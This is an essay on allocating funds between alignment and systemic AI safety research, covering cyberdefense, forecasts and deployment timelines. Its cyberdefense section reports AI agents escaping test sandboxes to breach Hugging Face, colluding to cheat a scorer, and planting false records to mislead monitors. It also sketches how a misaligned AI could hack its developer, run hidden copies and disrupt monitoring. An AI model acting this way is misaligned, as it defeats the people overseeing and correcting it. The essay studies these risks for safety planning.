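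Laboratory results are harder to translate into lower risk in the market. If researchers trained agents to honour agreements in a simulated market, and the agents kept 90 per cent of them instead of 60, that would be a real advance. But a funder couldn't estimate what share of the risk it would remove without knowing who would use the agents. A company might earn more with an agent that breaks its promises when nobody is looking. The choice between honest and dishonest agents would then be another race like the one in the table, and would need a rule or outside checks. Good results in simulations are therefore weak evidence for the invented 3 per cent. Even a small agreement between real companies to let each other's agents check their reviews would be much stronger evidence.

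### Critch's ranking of research areas

In November 2020, a few months before he published his stories, Critch ranked multi-agent work above much alignment research in "Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety". He later argued that large technology companies will pay for alignment research because they want systems that do what they ask, but that nobody has the same incentive to work out how companies and countries with powerful AI should bargain with one another. He therefore thought one more researcher would do more good working on bargaining. He said he would send additional researchers to alignment instead if the largest technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies want.

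Critch's view therefore depends on how the companies behave, and so far their behaviour supports his premise. OpenAI gave up a launch because GPT-6.1 Astra went beyond its permitted tasks. But the episode is also evidence that a rich company can try hard to control its models and still fail. His argument holds only if companies succeed, or at least get close enough that another alignment researcher would make little difference.

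One reply to the ranking is that aligned AI could do the cooperation research itself. Owners of capable systems that serve them could ask those systems to design better ways of bargaining, and each system would have a reason to become a more trustworthy partner if others might do the same. This would make alignment the more urgent problem. The argument is weakest for the period before such systems are good at bargaining. Military leaders might see an AI succeed at many other tasks and assume that it negotiates well too. It could then advise them to make threats that commit both sides to war. Research done beforehand could supply tests that show the AI is bad at bargaining. Sceptics doubt that leaders would hand over such decisions completely, or that an AI good enough to get the job would be so bad at foreseeing a war.

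A stronger objection to the grants is that the most important failures of cooperation may come while people are still building advanced AI, between the companies and governments deciding how fast to go. Experiments with groups of artificial agents would do little to help those negotiations. A funder who believes this should look to diplomacy and regulation, which are outside both fields.

### How the split changes

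The table uses the invented inputs of the running example and changes only the row for gradual failure.

| Probability of gradual failure | Share alignment removes | Share systemic removes | Systemic share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 3% | 22% |
| 5% | 1% | 3% | 29.5% |
| 20% | 1% | 3% | 41% |
| 20% | 1% | 1% | 27% |
| 20% | 1% | 0% | 17% |
| 20% | 5% | 3% | 25% |

Raising the probability from zero to 20 per cent nearly doubles the systemic share if systemic research removes 3 per cent of the risk. If it removes only 1 per cent, the share is lower than in the original example, even though the danger is four times as likely. The two shares are equal when systemic research removes about 1.3 per cent. Below that, a funder who becomes convinced of the danger and also learns how little systemic research can do about it should move money towards alignment. These percentages cover the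 whole systemic field, so forecasting and decision tools could provide some of the reduction even if cooperation research provided none.

If funding starts at the invented split of 80 and 20, a small funder would choose systemic research in every row except the one where it removes no risk. Even a funder who dismisses gradual failure altogether would narrowly choose it, because the other two paths justify a 22 per cent share for systemic research, slightly more than the 20 per cent it starts with.

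The last row is for a funder who sides with Christiano against Critch. She thinks that gradual failure is twice as likely as takeover but that both come mainly from misaligned systems, so alignment research removes 5 per cent of each risk. She gives systemic research 25 per cent of the budget, less than she would have given it when she thought gradual failure was half as likely as takeover.

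## Whether AI for cyberdefense prevents catastrophes or only everyday harm

In the running example, reducing the risks of takeover and catastrophic attack accounts for five-eighths of the sum for systemic research, and most of that would have to come from cyberdefense. The example uses invented figures, assuming that a larger systemic field would remove 1 per cent of the risk of takeover and 5 per cent of the risk of a catastrophic attack. A sceptic would put both figures close to zero, even if she accepted that the research works, because she thinks it prevents everyday harm rather than catastrophes.

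For example, Anthropic reports that a bank with early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at hacking, used it to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. The formula gives this no weight because it counts only reductions in the chance of catastrophe. A funder has to work out how weak computer security could lead to a catastrophe, and whether the tools she pays for would prevent it.

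### Four routes to catastrophe

One way a cyberattack could lead to catastrophe is through the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's monitoring, or retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Thieves could use it to design a pathogen for a catastrophic attack, or add to the risk of AI takeover by carelessly running a misaligned model. Defenders have to protect a handful of companies against the world's best hackers, including those working for states, and a single failure is permanent because nobody can recall a copied file. Hendrycks writes that the spread of powerful models may be worse than the spread of nuclear weapons, but he rated the importance of cyberdefense only two out of three because reckless groups may be able to build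 such models themselves.

Human-directed attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water supplies, can be catastrophic. A short failure in one town would be harmful, but an attack would probably have to disable much of a country for weeks to count as a catastrophe. To prevent catastrophes, defenders therefore need to make sure that one flaw can't give attackers access to hundreds of plants at once and that operators can restore service quickly, but they don't need to stop every break-in.

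Cyberattacks could also start or widen a war. A government that loses part of its grid or its military communications might think an invasion is coming and strike first, perhaps at the wrong country. Hendrycks describes a slower version, in which large automated attacks worsen relations between great powers, which then hurry to build new weapons. A funder can count the war as a catastrophic attack and any takeover by hastily built AI systems in the takeover row. Defence would have to make attacks less likely to succeed, and so less tempting, and help victims quickly identify the attacker. Finding software flaws helps prevent successful attacks but does little to identify who is behind them.

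The last route concerns AI takeover. An AI system that acts outside its authorized limits might break into its own developer's computers, run copies of itself without the staff's knowledge, and interfere with monitoring or the training of later models. The defences would have to hold against an attacker already inside the network, with legitimate access to parts of it. They would also have to let people shut the system down before it spreads.

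### What models can do to an undefended network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated 32-step attack that ends in control of a company's whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

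A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that the newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. That simulation concerns operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.

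Nobody was defending these networks. The models started with access to them and faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI draws no conclusion about well-defended systems. A small water company with old equipment and nobody on duty at night may resemble the simulation. An AI developer or a military command should be much harder to attack, and those targets matter most for theft of model weights and escalation.

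AISI also estimates how long a task can be, in hours of expert work, before a model's success rate falls below 80 per cent. In November 2025 it thought this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had lowered the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. The exact pace is uncertain, since only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more and the newest models complete nearly all of them.

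These results are a reason to think a catastrophic attack is more likely, but they don't show how far research could reduce that probability. Estimating that requires evidence about defence.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with fewer safeguards than it uses in its public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents escaped their isolated test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

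For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board to help one another cheat, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The agents that Chen and colleagues caught cheating were also trying to get a better score, but they did nothing on this scale.

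The breach makes a catastrophe caused by AI systems acting outside their limits much more plausible. It is more mixed evidence about the value of research, because OpenAI already had tools that could have stopped the attack, and a grant for better monitors would not have made the company use them or act on earlier warnings. OpenAI estimates that its monitors, which read the models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but nobody had turned them on for these tests. An internal team had noticed agents getting onto the internet in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July didn't understand how serious this was, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings.

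Better detection of software flaws might have helped, though. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment and believed it was secure, but the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in another company's software. If someone had searched that software with a capable model first, its maker could have fixed the flaws. This is also a reason not to draw a sharp line between general defence and protecting AI developers, who depend on the same software as everyone else.

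OpenAI's remedies for the breach include security work (stronger isolation and less internet access), but also more monitoring and new alignment training. A funder who raises her estimate for cyberdefense because of the breach should therefore raise her estimate for alignment research too. Monitoring also has a weakness, because agents can plant false records of what they are doing. They did so in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts that Greenblatt and his colleagues examined. These attempts were easy to spot, but more careful agents could make such records useless as evidence.

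Hugging Face caught and contained the attack, then disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI came forward five days later, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts. A company in this position can report the break-in to the police and wait, but a government that suspects a rival of attacking its early-warning network might feel it has only hours to act.

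### Finding flaws and getting them fixed

The best public test of automated defence is the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA's contest for systems that find and patch software flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that in the final, the seven teams' systems, working without human help, found 54 of the 63 flaws planted in real software (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent). In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37 per cent and patched 25 per cent. The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11 of them. They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, and each completed task cost about $152. The final used $359,000 of computing, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

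Afterwards DARPA offered the teams up to $1.4 million to secure important software outside the contest. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000, Cybersecurity Dive reports. They had much less success with critical infrastructure operators. Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five. Some operators didn't understand how the tools would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were enough, and others couldn't get permission. Trail of Bits, which came second, did better with medical devices. It worked through the US health department and has helped fix many flaws.

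AI companies have started programmes that give defenders early access to their strongest models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with partners that include Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). The programme then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes a focus on sectors such as power, water and healthcare, which are the right ones for preventing a catastrophic attack.

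Anthropic has also used its models to search open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. The May figures below come from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the November figures come from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard.

| Flaws in open-source software | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
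| Not known to have a patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a patch doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, while the backlog tripled. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because a serious flaw takes about two weeks to patch on average, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. Mozilla, which pays engineers to work on Firefox, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in a single version. People who can check and repair software are in short supply, most of all where nobody pays them.

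Some of the findings are also poor. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports. He found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier was puzzled that almost nobody had patched the flaws and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release the details.

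*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, is harsher still. Garrity counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, fewer than the 629 on its dashboard. He also traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited just two of them. This may mean that the flaws are of little use to attackers, or that the defence worked because owners installed the patches in time, so the low number is weak evidence either way.

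### Whether AI favours attack or defence

Attackers and defenders can use the same AI tools to find software flaws. But defenders also have to fix the flaws they find, and users then have to install the fixes. If finding flaws gets faster but fixing them and installing the fixes don't, attackers can gain even when defenders have better models.

Suppose a defender finds a flaw today. Its maintainer needs 14 days to write a patch, and users take another 45 days to install it, which is roughly how long Anthropic waits after a patch before publishing details. The flaw is open for 59 days. An attacker who would have needed a year to find it independently is too late, but if AI cuts that search to 20 days (an invented figure), the attacker has 39 days to use the flaw. Once both sides are looking, a faster search tool for the defender doesn't shorten those 39 days. But if the patch takes one day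 and users install it within a week, the flaw closes after 8 days, before the attacker finds it.

The DARPA results suggest that writing a patch is no longer the slowest step, at least for flaws like those in the contest. The slowest step may now be testing and installing the patch. Infrastructure operators often run customized equipment that is hard to test patches on, and some of it can't be patched at all. Andrew Carney, who managed the contest, told Cybersecurity Dive that his conversations with operators are mostly about the AI systems' ability to check their own repairs. Research on checking repairs would probably help a power company more than a better tool for finding flaws.

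In the long run, AI could help defenders more than attackers. A software maker can use it to search code before release, leaving attackers only the flaws its own model missed. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports Mozilla's argument that AI could eventually end the era of "zero-days", flaws that attackers can exploit before the maker has a patch. This is more plausible for a browser that updates itself than for old industrial machinery.

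Early access is meant to get defenders through the dangerous period in between. When Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 unknown flaws before its release, Logan Graham of Anthropic called it a race between defenders and attackers (Axios, *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*, 2026). The head start helps less if maintainers spend it working through a backlog. HotHardware also reports that Google has confirmed the first case of real attackers using a zero-day exploit developed by AI. From January 2027, Anthropic plans to give maintainers 30 days, rather than the usual 90, before it discloses serious flaws (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). Patching will therefore have to speed up a lot.

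The evidence suggests that AI probably helps defenders who can patch quickly and, for some years, helps attackers against those who can't, though I can't confidently say which side gains for every target.

### The case that this is ordinary security work

Most losses from computer crime come from fraud and from ransomware attacks, where criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. These criminals want victims who can pay, so they have little to gain from a collapsed power grid. Attackers who could cause a catastrophe are more likely to work for a state. States already have skilled hackers, and fear of retaliation may restrain them more than a lack of software flaws to exploit does. Research on AI for cyberdefense could therefore halve losses from crime but barely change the risk of a catastrophic attack.

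Companies also pay for protection without help from donors. Anthropic's business customers used one of its products to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, according to Techzine. Hendrycks's top neglectedness rating for cyberdefense is out of date.

The objection about takeover is that a capable misaligned system may have alternatives to hacking. If defenders made hacking harder, it could instead persuade people to help it, earn money and hire them, or wait until a company gives it control of the network. Suppose half of all takeover attempts would depend on hacking and a larger field would block 4 per cent of those. That would remove 2 per cent of takeover risk if the blocked systems gave up, but only 1 per cent, the figure in the running example, if half of the blocked systems succeeded by another method.

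Hendrycks lists a further objection, that protecting particular models may be worthwhile but improving security in general is not. On this view, fixing thousands of flaws in ordinary software matters little if the few dangerous targets remain vulnerable. A more radical objection he lists is that a powerful system is about as dangerous in its developer's hands as in a thief's. Someone who believes this should worry little about stolen model weights, but could still worry about attacks on power grids.

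The market objection is weakest for the poorer organisations that Zaremba wants to help. Many hospitals, small utilities and open-source maintainers can't buy the protection they need. Equipment makers also build open-source packages into their products, so a flaw in one package can spread to other organisations, and one repair can protect plants whose operators have never heard of the project. But a donor who wants to prevent catastrophes should favour the packages that many critical systems share. A tool that protects one hospital from extortion may deserve support from a health charity, but it adds almost nothing to the case for funding systemic research.

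Security at AI developers guards against both thieves and the developer's own AI agents, so one improvement can reduce the risk of both catastrophic attack and takeover. But the developers are rich and have their own reasons to pay for it. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues and put sensitive models on restricted computing clusters. A donor would add most by funding protection beyond what a company would choose for itself. A company loses money if a rival copies its model, but most of the harm from a terrorist attack with that model would fall on other people. Strong isolation also slows research. OpenAI says its own security improvements caused significant costs and delays, and a company that fears losing its lead has a reason to settle for less protection.

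### Flaw finding or model weights

Suppose a funder could make either of two $1 million grants. The first pays a team to look for flaws in open-source software. At about $10,000 per flaw, the rate DARPA paid after its contest, the team would find 100. If maintainers patched them as often as they have patched the flaws Anthropic disclosed, 12 would be fixed. DARPA's teams supplied patches for some of the flaws they found, so the number could be higher.

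Other people would have found some of these flaws anyway. Of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger, 1,654 are duplicates, which Garrity takes as a sign that others are finding and fixing the same flaws. The grant would prevent a catastrophe only if it fixed a flaw that attackers would otherwise have used to cause one before anyone else fixed it. A dozen patches are very unlikely to include such a flaw. The same million might do more by paying engineers to clear the backlog in the packages that power and water companies use.

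The second grant pays one team to develop a way for researchers to use a model without anyone being able to copy its weights, and another team to try to defeat that method. The work might produce nothing, or developers might decide the method slows them down too much. But if two or three developers adopted it, it would protect nearly everything this route puts at risk.

We can roughly compare the two grants by the size of the risks they address. Suppose, to use invented shares, that stolen weights account for a fifth of the 3 per cent risk of catastrophic attack and a twentieth of the 10 per cent risk of takeover, or 1.1 percentage points in total. Suppose also that attacks on infrastructure account for another fifth of the attack risk, or 0.6 points. To do as much good, the flaw-finding grant would have to cut the infrastructure risk by a proportion 1.8 times as large as the other grant's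 cut to the risk from stolen weights. That seems unlikely with a dozen patches spread over a whole economy.

The benefit of securing a model's weights depends on how long that model stays more dangerous than the ones anyone can download. OpenAI expects that open-source models will soon be about as capable as the ones that attacked Hugging Face. If anyone can download an equally dangerous model a year after a theft, preventing the theft delays the danger by only a year. That delay could still be valuable if defenders use it to install patches.

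A strict reader of the 2021 scheme would also exclude part of the second grant, because a model that detects unusual attempts to copy weights is systemic safety research but a better lock on a server room is ordinary engineering. A funder who wants the security more than the research should pay for both but count only the first toward the systemic share. Before paying for either, she should ask a developer to commit to testing the results.

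### How the split changes

The table keeps the other invented inputs of the running example, including the 3 per cent of gradual failure that systemic research removes.

| Share of takeover risk that systemic research removes | Share of attack risk that it removes | Systemic share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 14% |
| 1% | 0% | 21% |
| 0% | 5% | 24% |
| 1% | 5% | 29.5% |
| 3% | 0% | 32% |
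| 3% | 5% | 39% |

Someone who thinks cyberdefense prevents only everyday harm, and that no other systemic research helps against takeover or attacks, should give systemic research 14 per cent of the funding, all of it to address gradual failure. At the invented starting split of 80 and 20, a small funder who believed this would also choose alignment research. She would have to be quite pessimistic, because systemic research remains the better choice unless it does less than about 36 per cent of the good the example assumes it does against takeover and attacks.

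Takeover affects the result more than attacks do because it is more than three times as likely in the example. If research removed 3 per cent of takeover risk and none of the attack risk, the systemic share would be larger than under the original assumptions. A funder who saw the AISI results might raise her estimate of the probability of a catastrophic attack from 3 to 10 per cent. Her systemic share would then rise to 41 per cent if research still removed 5 per cent of that risk, but fall to 19 per cent if it removed none.

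The slow uptake among infrastructure operators is a good reason to estimate that AI for cyberdefense removes less than 5 per cent of attack risk. The Hugging Face breach is a reason to estimate that it removes somewhat more than 1 per cent of takeover risk, though 3 per cent looks optimistic given that OpenAI had left working monitors switched off. If both figures are 2 per cent, the systemic share of funding is 30 per cent, almost the same as in the original example, but the funder would spend more of it on security at AI developers and on getting patches installed, and less on finding new flaws.

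## How much time is left for research to be used

In the running example, the mean wait for transformative AI is 4 years, alignment research takes 2 years to be put to use, and systemic research takes 4. These figures are invented. Forecasts made in 2026 for the arrival of advanced AI range from 2027 to the middle of the century.

### Arrival forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has some of the shortest timelines. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This means AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best researchers without any AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of this happening in 2027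 somewhat below 50 per cent, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

Two older forecasts use different milestones. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus listed a question about "weakly general" AI, a single system that passes several tests of conversation, reasoning and game playing. A stricter question also requires physical skills, such as assembling a model car. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked when AI would outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Superforecasters are people who have predicted events unusually well.

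| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July | General AI, including physical skills | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Better than top professionals in all mainly non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
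| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

Some of the spread in dates comes from the definitions. A superhuman AI researcher could exist in one company's data centre while most office workers still had their jobs. A funder needs a different date, the last one when research can still prevent a catastrophe. That date might come soon after the first superhuman AI researcher if the catastrophe is a takeover, or years after AI can do every office job if it is a gradual failure.

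### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Lifland had expected a superhuman AI researcher in about 2030. He changed his mind mainly because of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do by themselves. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing employees. They concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

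The main public evidence is Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The 1.9 estimate could be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

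Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* recounts that Anthropic's employees reported being about 12 times as productive with its best internal model, but METR gave these answers very little weight. They came from informal polls, and speeding up employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

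METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

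### Why forecasters read the same evidence differently

Even the AI Futures Project gets a range of dates from METR's report. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If they extrapolate the recent improvement in models' research taste (their judgement about which experiments are worth running), a superhuman researcher arrives between July and September 2027. Extrapolating employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model gives an earlier date, February 2027, when they keep only the runs that match METR's estimate, because it also includes the effect of faster research on later research. In August, even the most aggressive version of this model put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 per cent.

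A second disagreement is about how far the trend has to go. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, point out that nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. If the horizon were 16 hours and doubled every four months, it would reach a month of work in a little over a year and ten years of work in almost three and a half years. If each doubling instead took 10 per cent less time than the one before, it would reach ten years of work in about 26 months.

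Others expect the trend to weaken. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the fast growth since 2024 came partly from a rapid increase in spending on reinforcement learning, and will probably slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the computing budget. Before METR's investigation, Todd also suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos Preview might owe its strength to an unusually large increase in training compute. METR has since found that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which weakens this explanation in Anthropic's case but doesn't rule out a later slowdown.

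Estimates of the pace of AI progress also depend on what is measured. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75 per cent. By November, comparing instead how much AI speeds up research, they thought reality was five months ahead of the scenario. Better data may not settle the matter soon, since METR warned on 20 November that models' abilities in AI research are becoming harder to measure.

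### What the wait does to the split

In the formula, the wait affects the split only through the difference between the two times to use:

k_S / k_A = (systemic sum / alignment sum) × exp(−(L_S − L_A) / T)

In the running example, systemic research takes two years longer than the other field, so a short wait lowers its value more. Its share of the budget falls from 29.5 to 20 per cent if the mean wait is 2 years, and rises to 38 per cent if it is 20 years. If both fields took four years, T would cancel out, and a short wait would make all research less valuable without favouring either field.

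Forecasters usually give a median, the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not. Under the formula's assumption of a constant monthly chance, the mean wait is 1.44 times the median wait. A funder whose deadline is the arrival of the superhuman researcher, and whose median forecast for it is one year away, should therefore use a mean of 1.44 years, which gives systemic research 15 per cent. The stricter Metaculus date, five years later, adds 20 points to that share, bringing it to 35 per cent. The experts' date of 2050 is another 17 years away but adds only 4 points, for a share of 39 per cent. A small funder facing the invented starting split of 80 and 20 should switch from alignment to systemic research once the mean wait exceeds about 2 years.

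Suppose the funder can't decide whom to believe and gives equal chances to a mean wait of 1 year and one of 20. The formula then gives systemic research 36 per cent, close to the answer for 20 years alone. If the wait is short, hardly any of the research arrives in time, so most of the good either field can do comes from the case where the wait is long. A serious chance of very short timelines therefore needn't dominate her grants, but this holds only if she can't find quicker projects.

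### Which projects take longest

The times below are guesses, and the chances follow from them.

| Project | Time to use | In time, mean wait 2 years | In time, mean wait 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation method | 6 months | 78% | 95% |
| Patching tool | 1 year | 61% | 90% |
| Training technique | 2 years | 37% | 82% |
| New institution | 4 years | 14% | 67% |
| Alignment theory | 6 years | 5% | 55% |

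The guess for evaluations is based on METR's work at Anthropic, which took less than three months from the first day on site to publication. The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts five days later. But informing a forecaster is easier than getting a company to delay a model, and METR started with methods and contacts that a new team wouldn't have.

DARPA's contest is the best precedent for the patching tool. Its teams were finding flaws in real projects within a year of the final, but they had already spent the contest building their systems, so a project that starts from nothing would probably take longer. One year is far too short for power companies, and four years may be closer.

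New training techniques used to take years to reach products. Researchers published the method behind RLHF in 2017, and ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Developers now release models more often, which gives them many more chances to adopt a new method. Todd notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5. If two years are left, most of that time can go to the research itself.

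An institution can be set up quickly. Britain created its AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the institute was offering grants a year later. The four years allow for getting officials to rely on its work, which is slower. The figure for alignment theory is the least reliable of the five, because there is no comparable theory whose adoption could serve as a guide.

This order does not separate the two fields, because systemic research includes the patching tool and may depend on the new institution, while alignment research includes both the training technique and the theory. The next table compares the running example with a choice between a patching tool (1 year) and alignment theory (6 years), with the benefits unchanged.

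| Mean wait | Systemic share, running example | Systemic share, patching tool against theory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20% | 89% |
| 4 years | 29.5% | 71% |
| 10 years | 36% | 53% |
| 20 years | 38% | 47% |

In the last column, shorter timelines favour systemic research. Both columns approach 41 per cent as the wait grows, since time then stops mattering.

The 89 per cent figure overstates the patching tool's share, because it assumes that one tool would lower risk as much as the whole systemic field. If the tool lowered risk only a fifth as much, it should get 63 per cent with a mean wait of 2 years, but only 15 per cent with a mean wait of 20. Theory would then get the larger share if the mean wait were longer than two and a half years.

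### Foundations or quick results

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that an hour of work aimed directly at a threat usually does more good late, when people can see the threat more clearly. Some other work is better done early. A field's direction is easier to change while the field is small, and people who improve their skills or recruit others early make all the later work more productive. Some problems also have steps that must be done in order, and even a large number of researchers can't rush through them at the end.

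By this argument, a funder who expects ten years should fund researcher training and early work on alignment theory, and leave most patching tools for later. A funder who expects only two years should fund those tools now.

Quick results also go out of date, which the formula doesn't account for. Suppose a patching tool is useful from the end of year 1 until the end of year 3, when attackers have switched to other methods, while a theory is useful from year 6 onwards. If the mean wait for transformative AI is 2 years, there is a 38 per cent chance that it arrives while the tool is useful and a 5 per cent chance that it arrives after the theory is ready. If the mean wait is 10 years, the chances are 16 and 55 per cent. If both would remove the same share of the risk, the theory is the better choice when the mean wait is longer than about 4.7 years.

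A funder can also save her money. Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer modelled this choice in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022). In their model, a funder invests her capital and decides each year how much to spend on research and on gaining influence, without knowing when advanced AI will arrive. They tentatively concluded that funders together should spend at least 5 per cent of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35 per cent. Funders were then spending at most 3 per cent.

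In the running example, delaying a project by one year multiplies its chance of being in time by exp(−1/T), where T is the mean wait in years. To make up for that, the saved money would have to grow during the year by 65 per cent if the mean wait is 2 years, 28 per cent if it is 4, and 5 per cent if it is 20. This calculation leaves out diminishing returns, which are a reason to spread spending over several years, and assumes that a dollar buys the same amount of research next year.

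### When AI systems do most of the research

That last assumption may well be wrong. Automated researchers can already work cheaply on problems with a clear score, and METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role at Anthropic. If such systems could later repeat a two-year project in a week, funding it today is a poor use of money unless people need the result sooner.

This favours preparation, because automated researchers will need tests that are hard to cheat on and people who can tell whether their work is sound. The first automated researchers also need to be trustworthy. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. Research on checking these systems must therefore be done early, even if the systems later do most of the other alignment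 work.

Faster research doesn't shorten the time adoption takes. Suppose alignment's two years are 18 months of research and 6 months of adoption, while systemic research needs one year of research and three of adoption. If AI makes the research five times as fast, the totals fall to 0.8 years for alignment and 3.2 for systemic research. The gap between the fields grows from 2 years to 2.4, and the systemic share falls from 29.5 to 27.5 per cent if the mean wait is unchanged. A systemic funder would gain more by paying for adoption now, for example by recruiting power companies as testers before a tool is built.

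### A deliberate slowdown

Most forecasts of short timelines assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a deliberate slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Amodei has since published a second essay on what AI legislation should include, which Mowshowitz discusses in *AI #197*. METR's findings, which cover the weeks before and after Amodei's first call, show no sign that Anthropic itself had slowed down.

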